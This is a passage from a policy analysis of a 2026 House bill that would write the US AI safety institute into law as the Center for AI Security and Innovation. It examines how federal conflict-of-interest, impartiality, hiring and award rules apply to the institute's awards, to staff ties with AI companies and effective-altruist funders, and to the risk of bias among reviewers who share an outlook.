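| Company leaders' call for a slower pace, September | Fear of losing control of AI | The New York Post, which singled out Amodei; Pentagon officials attacked the movement days later |
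| Renaming, autumn | Trump's preferred word for AI | Nobody on record |
| Informal reporting to the White House, autumn | None | Nobody on record |

None of the cases where someone blamed effective altruism involved the institute. Officials could still have had private motives, particularly for the reporting line, which nobody has given a reason for.

### The bill to write the institute into law

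While the White House was restricting the institute, the House Science Committee was trying to make it permanent. On 18 June, Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9363, with four co-sponsors, including Valerie Foushee and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin. Obernolte, Foushee and Zoe Lofgren, still the committee's senior Democrat, had all signed the December 2023 letter that questioned the institute's plans for research awards. Lofgren wanted the institute to get more money than the bill offered.

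The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in late June, in a package with nine others. In its summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the committee stressed that the institute would have no power to regulate. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

The bill would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep it inside NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text drafted for the committee's vote, requires the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director within three months. It authorises $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation, and the law would expire after five years. The institute's duties would include testing American and foreign models for threats such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological,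 radiological and nuclear weapons, but the bill does not list loss of human control.

The substitute has no clause on conflicts of interest or outside funding. It does not restrict who may work at the institute based on past employers, grants or beliefs. It also sets no rules for awards to outside researchers, a notable gap because the 2023 signatories had asked for a better award process. They had also asked for better science, which the bill partly addresses by requiring the institute's publications to go through NIST's normal internal review where "practicable and appropriate".

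Several provisions would make the old disputes about staff more likely to return:

- **Fast hiring.** The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That would help the institute compete with AI companies. It would also permit the kind of quick, hand-picked appointment that NIST staff reportedly resented in Christiano's case.
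- **Borrowed staff.** An annual report to Congress would have to cover gaps in staffing and recommend ways to fill them, including fellowships and temporary workers from outside the government. Cruz had attacked arrangements like these in 2024 because Open Philanthropy and others could pay the salaries. The bill leaves the question of who may pay to general federal law.
- **Optional publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations. The bill would therefore put the choice in the hands of the institute's head, but it would not end the silence if that person preferred to say nothing.

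The committee argued mostly about money. Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, telling colleagues that nobody yet knew exactly what the institute needed, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Lofgren said she would have supported it. Transformer's sources attributed the lower figure to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. At a hearing on 22 July, six weeks after the Journal reported the halt to the institute's publications, Kratsios agreed that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources" and said it needed them to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" in government.

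Wang did report that Anthropic ranked first among 2025–26 contributors to the campaign committee of Obernolte, the bill's sponsor. Federal law forbids companies to give directly to candidates, so such rankings count money from a company's employees and affiliated political committees. The donations are a reason to ask whose interests the bill serves, since Anthropic benefits from a credible government tester with no power to regulate it. But Obernolte's interest in the institute goes back to the 2023 letter, and every Democrat and Republican who voted in committee backed the bill.

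That vote came before the September attacks, so it doesn't show how Republicans would vote after them. Some people told Forlini that the attacks could undo the agreement the parties were starting to reach on AI rules. But the committee had already had plenty of chances to turn against the institute over effective altruism. By June, Cruz's letters, Hegseth's attack on Anthropic and VentureBeat's report on Christiano were all public, and the members still voted to double the institute's budget.

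## What federal conflict-of-interest and award rules say about such ties

The House bill would leave conflicts of interest at the institute to general federal law, mainly a criminal statute, an ethics regulation, and separate rules on hiring and awards. These rules deal quite well with an official who owns shares in a company or has just left it, but they were not written for a donor who funds much of a research field, or for a belief that many people in the field share.

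### The criminal ban on acting with a financial interest

Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title bars executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also covers the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners, any organisation she serves as officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom she is discussing or has arranged a future job. The government's ethics office explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that the matter and the interest must have a close causal link.

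The statute covers more than contracts and disputes between named parties. Congress once applied a narrower rule, limited to such matters, to Interior Department staff, but repealed it in 1989. An official with shares in an AI company might therefore have to stay out of both tests of that company's model and guidance for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. However, voluntary guidance might not affect the value of her shares directly enough for the statute to apply.

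She can comply by recusing herself or by selling the shares. She can also ask the official who appointed her for a written waiver, which must come before she acts and state that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity. Anyone can request a copy of the waiver, though the agency may black out parts of it. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal case data, lists two for fiscal year 2026.

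### The impartiality rule

The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) covers ties that may involve no money. An official has a "covered relationship" with close relatives, people she does business with, anyone she has worked for in the past year, and organisations in which she is active. If one of them is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she must not take part unless her agency authorises it. The CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains that a grant or contract is such a matter but general rulemaking is not.

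The agency can authorise an employee to work on a matter if its need for her work outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. It may consider how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. Her reputation for honesty is irrelevant. If the relationship is with a former employer, recusal lasts one year from her resignation there.

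Being active in an organisation means helping to run it, speaking for it or spending significant time promoting its programmes. Paying dues or donating is not enough. An official who gives 10% of her income under the Giving What We Can pledge would not have a covered relationship with Giving What We Can because of the pledge alone, but a recent director of the Centre for Effective Altruism would have one with the centre. According to a note at the end of the rule, it should not be read to suggest that employees should stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views".

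| Kind of tie | Criminal ban | Impartiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Covers the official's own interests and those of close family and of organisations she serves | Covers business and contractual relationships |
| Employment | Covers current and arranged future jobs | Adds jobs held in the past year |
| Membership | Covers only officers, directors, trustees and employees | Adds active participants, except in political parties |
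| Belief | Not covered | Expressly not a reason for recusal |

Managers may decline to give an employee certain work because of impartiality concerns that the rules do not cover, according to a note in the same set of rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. An institute director could therefore assign a sensitive test to someone else without finding that anyone had a conflict.

### Outside salaries and part-time officials

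Section 209 of the criminal code forbids outsiders to pay or top up an official's salary for government work. It exempts people who serve without federal pay, as well as "special government employees", whom the U.S. Code chapter *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) defines as temporary staff appointed for no more than 130 days in a year. This lets a part-time adviser keep an outside salary, but section 208 still applies to her. If she sits on a formal advisory committee, she can get a more generous waiver, which requires only that the need for her services outweigh the potential conflict.

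These rules allowed the fellows Open Philanthropy supported to work in agencies. A fellow on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must stay out of matters that affect the finances of the organisation lending her, but this ban does not extend to the donor funding that organisation. The ban does not apply to Congress, so it would not cover fellows in Senate offices.

### Hiring and award rules

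Federal merit principles require agencies to select staff on ability after fair and open competition, and to treat applicants fairly whatever their political affiliation. There are exceptions to speed up hiring, and in December 2023 the government's personnel office let agencies hire many AI specialists directly, without the usual rating and ranking of applicants.

Award rules depend on the kind of award. For contracts, the Competition in Contracting Act requires full and open competition unless an exception applies. Exceptions include urgency, a single suitable supplier, and the need to maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit. The agency must justify the exception in writing, and it cannot cite urgency caused by its own poor planning.

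Grants and cooperative agreements have looser rules. The law encourages competition for them where appropriate. An agency that opens a grant to competition must publish a notice and must normally review applications for discretionary awards on their merits.

### The planned award to RAND

*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a repost of Politico's article, described the money planned for RAND as research grants. If the awards were grants, the lack of notice that House members complained about was not necessarily illegal. NIST would have broken the rules if it had announced a competition and then ignored it, or if it had skipped the merit review. If the award was a contract, NIST would have needed a written justification, and either RAND's research capability or Biden's 270-day deadline might have been sufficient grounds.

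The ethics rules would have applied to the NIST officials who chose RAND. Section 208 would have required an official who sat on RAND's board, or was discussing a job there, to leave the decision to someone else. The impartiality rule would normally have required the same of an official who had left RAND within the previous year. NIST has not published the officials' names, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had such ties.

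Open Philanthropy's $16 million does not trigger any of these rules, because the money belonged to RAND, not to anyone at NIST, and Open Philanthropy was not a party to the award. Even a NIST official who had worked for Open Philanthropy the month before would not have had a covered relationship with RAND through that job, though she could have raised the matter and asked for advice.

RAND's help with drafting Biden's order raises a separate issue. Contracting rules guard against a company writing the specification for work it then wins, because it could tilt the terms in its own favor. The order specified the guidance NIST should produce but not the research it should buy, so RAND's drafting probably fell outside those rules. The remedy for both concerns was the open competition the House members had asked for.

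### Christiano's hiring

Christiano's clearest legal tie was his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he gave up in April 2024. The impartiality rule covers anyone who has served as a trustee in the past year. If it applied to him, he needed authorisation until about April 2025 to work on matters to which Anthropic was a party. Those included its August 2024 testing agreement and probably the test of Claude that the institute published that November.

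The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, so a reasonable person would probably question his impartiality even if a lawyer argued that he had served the trust and not the company. Employees with such doubts are supposed to follow the same procedure even when the relationship isn't one of those listed. It isn't publicly known whether he recused himself or received authorisation. Officials usually don't have to put a recusal in writing, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence either way.

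His other ties were weaker in law:

- **OpenAI.** He left in 2021, well outside the one-year limit, and wrote in the discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that he held no shares when he joined NIST. The promise not to disparage the company is harder to classify. A contract still in force could create a covered relationship, in which case OpenAI's decision to release former staff mattered legally as well as morally.
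- **The Alignment Research Center.** As its founder and head he would have had a covered relationship with it for a year after leaving. That would extend to METR, its offshoot and a partner of the institute, only if he had held a post there too.
- **Dario Amodei.** Financial News reported that the two once lived together. One of the rule's own examples concerns a Defense Department official testing a jet engine whose maker's aviation division is run by her lifelong best friend. She has no covered relationship with the company but could justifiably conclude that she should step aside. This would apply to Christiano only if the friendship was still close in 2024.

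The reported complaint that Commerce Secretary Raimondo had picked him personally falls under the merit principles. Whether NIST followed them depends on which hiring authority it used, whether it advertised the job, and whether it considered anyone else, none of which is public. If NIST broke the rules, the bodies that enforce civil-service law would be responsible for the remedy, and recusal would not fix the violation. His estimates of the risk from AI would not have triggered any of the ethics rules.

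### Burns's directorship

Collin Burns came from Anthropic in April 2026, so he had a covered relationship with the company until about April 2027. His earlier job at OpenAI had ended by December 2024 and no longer created one. The law thus gave the administration a reason, unrelated to its quarrel with Anthropic, to treat the two companies differently.

The usual remedy would have been for Burns to recuse himself from Anthropic's agreements and from tests of Claude for a year, with a deputy in charge of them. The ethics office gives a comparable example of a new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) employee whose former brokerage firm is under SEC investigation for insider trading. The SEC might keep her off the investigation but let her review a routine filing from the firm. Commerce could similarly have barred Burns from testing a Claude model but let him, say, arrange a meeting with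 the company.

Owning Anthropic shares would have been a bigger problem. AI companies commonly pay researchers partly in stock, but nobody has reported whether Burns owned any. If he did, section 208 would have covered his work on any matter that closely affected Anthropic's value, perhaps including tests of its rivals. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and a waiver would be difficult to justify if the head of the testing office had a large holding. Even so, neither rule required the department to remove him.

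### An adviser on the OpenAI Foundation's board

Christiano's position since September 2026 falls more clearly under the criminal ban. Section 208 attributes an organisation's financial interests to its directors, with no exception for nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake, 26% according to a commenter on Christiano's statement, in the company it controls. Under section 208, that interest counts as Christiano's, even though he wrote that he owned no shares.

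He could not resolve this by selling assets, so he had to give up the board seat, get a waiver or recuse himself. A waiver would have been hard to defend, because the appointing official would have had to find that a stake of that size was unlikely to affect his work. The easier waiver is available only to members of advisory committees. The Foundation announced a recusal from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

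That may leave a gap, because guidance on testing AI models is neither an evaluation nor specifically about OpenAI, but OpenAI is one of the few companies it would affect. Whether section 208 applies depends on how directly the guidance would change OpenAI's costs or income. It would be more likely to apply to a rule that all developers must pay for outside tests than to a paper on statistical methods. The Foundation did not say whether his recusal extends to guidance. The institute has not said whether he is a special government employee. Knowing his hours would help answer that, but section 208 would cover him either way.

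### Ties to industry

OpenAI, Google and other AI companies have a more direct financial interest in the institute's guidance than Open Philanthropy does, and some of them belong to the institute's consortium. Members are not federal officials, so they do not have to recuse themselves when the consortium discusses a test that would affect their own products. NIST can manage this conflict of interest by including competitors and critics and by leaving final decisions to its own staff.

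The law is also stricter about some industry arrangements than about Burns's. Government Executive (2026) reported on temporary government posts for company staff whose jobs would be held open. A job held open is an arrangement for future employment, so section 208 treats the company's financial interests as the employee's own for as long as she serves in government. Burns had left Anthropic, and if he had no shares and no promise of a job back, only the one-year rule would have applied to him.

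Section 207, which restricts former officials, covers Elizabeth Kelly's move from the institute to Anthropic. She could join the company, but she may never represent it to the government on a specific agreement or test that she handled personally and substantially. If she had discussed a job with Anthropic while still running the institute, section 208 would have required her to stop working immediately on matters affecting the company.

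David Sacks had investments in technology while he advised Trump on AI, and news organisations reported in 2025 that the White House had given him ethics waivers. Section 208 allows such waivers, which disclose a conflict without removing it. Axios reported that he left the White House job in 2026 for the President's council of science and technology advisers, and Fortune (2026) reported that he still held roles on several government technology committees. As a committee member he could qualify for the easier kind of waiver. Christiano's recusal was stricter than a waiver, although the two men's critics would probably disagree about whose conflict was more serious.

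Political gifts can fall outside the rules, as Open Philanthropy's grants did. In a November 2025 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) released, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios whether the administration planned to prop up AI companies with public money. She pointed to millions of dollars in contributions to Trump's new White House ballroom. Such gifts give no official a personal financial interest, so section 208 would not apply unless the donor also had a tie to the official.

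The same person can also have both effective-altruist and industry ties. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who joined Anthropic, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune. If he entered government now, the impartiality rule would apply to his recent employer, but his years at the largest funder of effective altruism would have no legal effect.

### Bias from a shared outlook

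Critics of effective altruism can accept all this and still have a serious complaint, even if everyone involved is honest and has no financial conflicts. An agency could hire testers who think AI may cause a catastrophe, give grants to researchers who agree, and ask others from the same circle to review the work. The testers would then tend to study the same dangers, accept the same assumptions and overlook the same mistakes.

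Reviewers help most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%, and four of the reviews add nothing.

The House members had something like this in mind when they called AI safety research "self-referential". But people who share one alarming premise may agree on little else. In the discussion under Christiano's statement, people repeatedly disagreed about how hard it is to control AI and whether to work with the companies.

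The usual reply is that excluding people for their beliefs would itself be a political test. The merit principles and the note to the impartiality rule support this view. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has limited the government's power to dismiss staff for party affiliation, except where affiliation matters to the job. Screening people for their beliefs would also not produce neutral testers, since someone certain that AI cannot escape human control could design weak tests for that danger.

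It also matters who would do the screening. In August 2026, House Science Committee Democrats accused Kratsios of apparently misleading the committee about his office's role in spending National Science Foundation money (*Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative*, 2026). One disputed point was his denial that political officials there had reviewed grant approvals. Whoever was right, the White House would invite the same suspicion if it checked researchers' views on AI.

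The reply is weaker when the belief is factual rather than moral, such as "AI has a 20% chance of killing most people." A manager may fairly ask how a candidate arrived at that estimate, just as she would ask a chemist about a surprising result. She can reject a candidate for poor reasoning, but rejecting everyone who reaches a certain number or has attended a certain conference would be different.

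### Competition, outside review and published methods

Open competition would let groups outside the usual circle apply, but an agency gets only what its notice requires. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on federal grants and AI, describes how housing officials bought security cameras with federal grant money and used them to watch their own residents. The grant terms did not forbid this, so the funding agency said no rule had been broken. If NIST wants to know who else funds an applicant's AI work, it should ask every applicant in the notice, because funding from an AI company matters at least as much as funding from a foundation.

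Competition alone would not help if all the judges came from the same circle. A panel on biological weapons needs laboratory biologists, and it should include at least one scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The panel could settle the method and the threshold for concern before anyone runs the test. If its members agreed beforehand that a 30% improvement would be worrying, neither the sceptics nor the researchers who fear catastrophe could easily dismiss a result that went against their view.

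Publishing methods lets outsiders check the work whatever they think of its authors. Senator Budd made a related argument for letting the institute publish, writing that more of its research would help companies that build models and benchmarks, according to his office. Some tests must stay secret, because a full set of questions about making a pathogen would be dangerous. In those cases a second government laboratory could repeat the test, and the institute could publish the design, the number of trials and the margin of error without the questions.

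A competition can take months, and an office with a budget of about $10 million a year can't run one for every small project. The institute could reserve full competitions and outside panels for large awards and for findings that might delay a model's release, and publish a short justification whenever it skips them.
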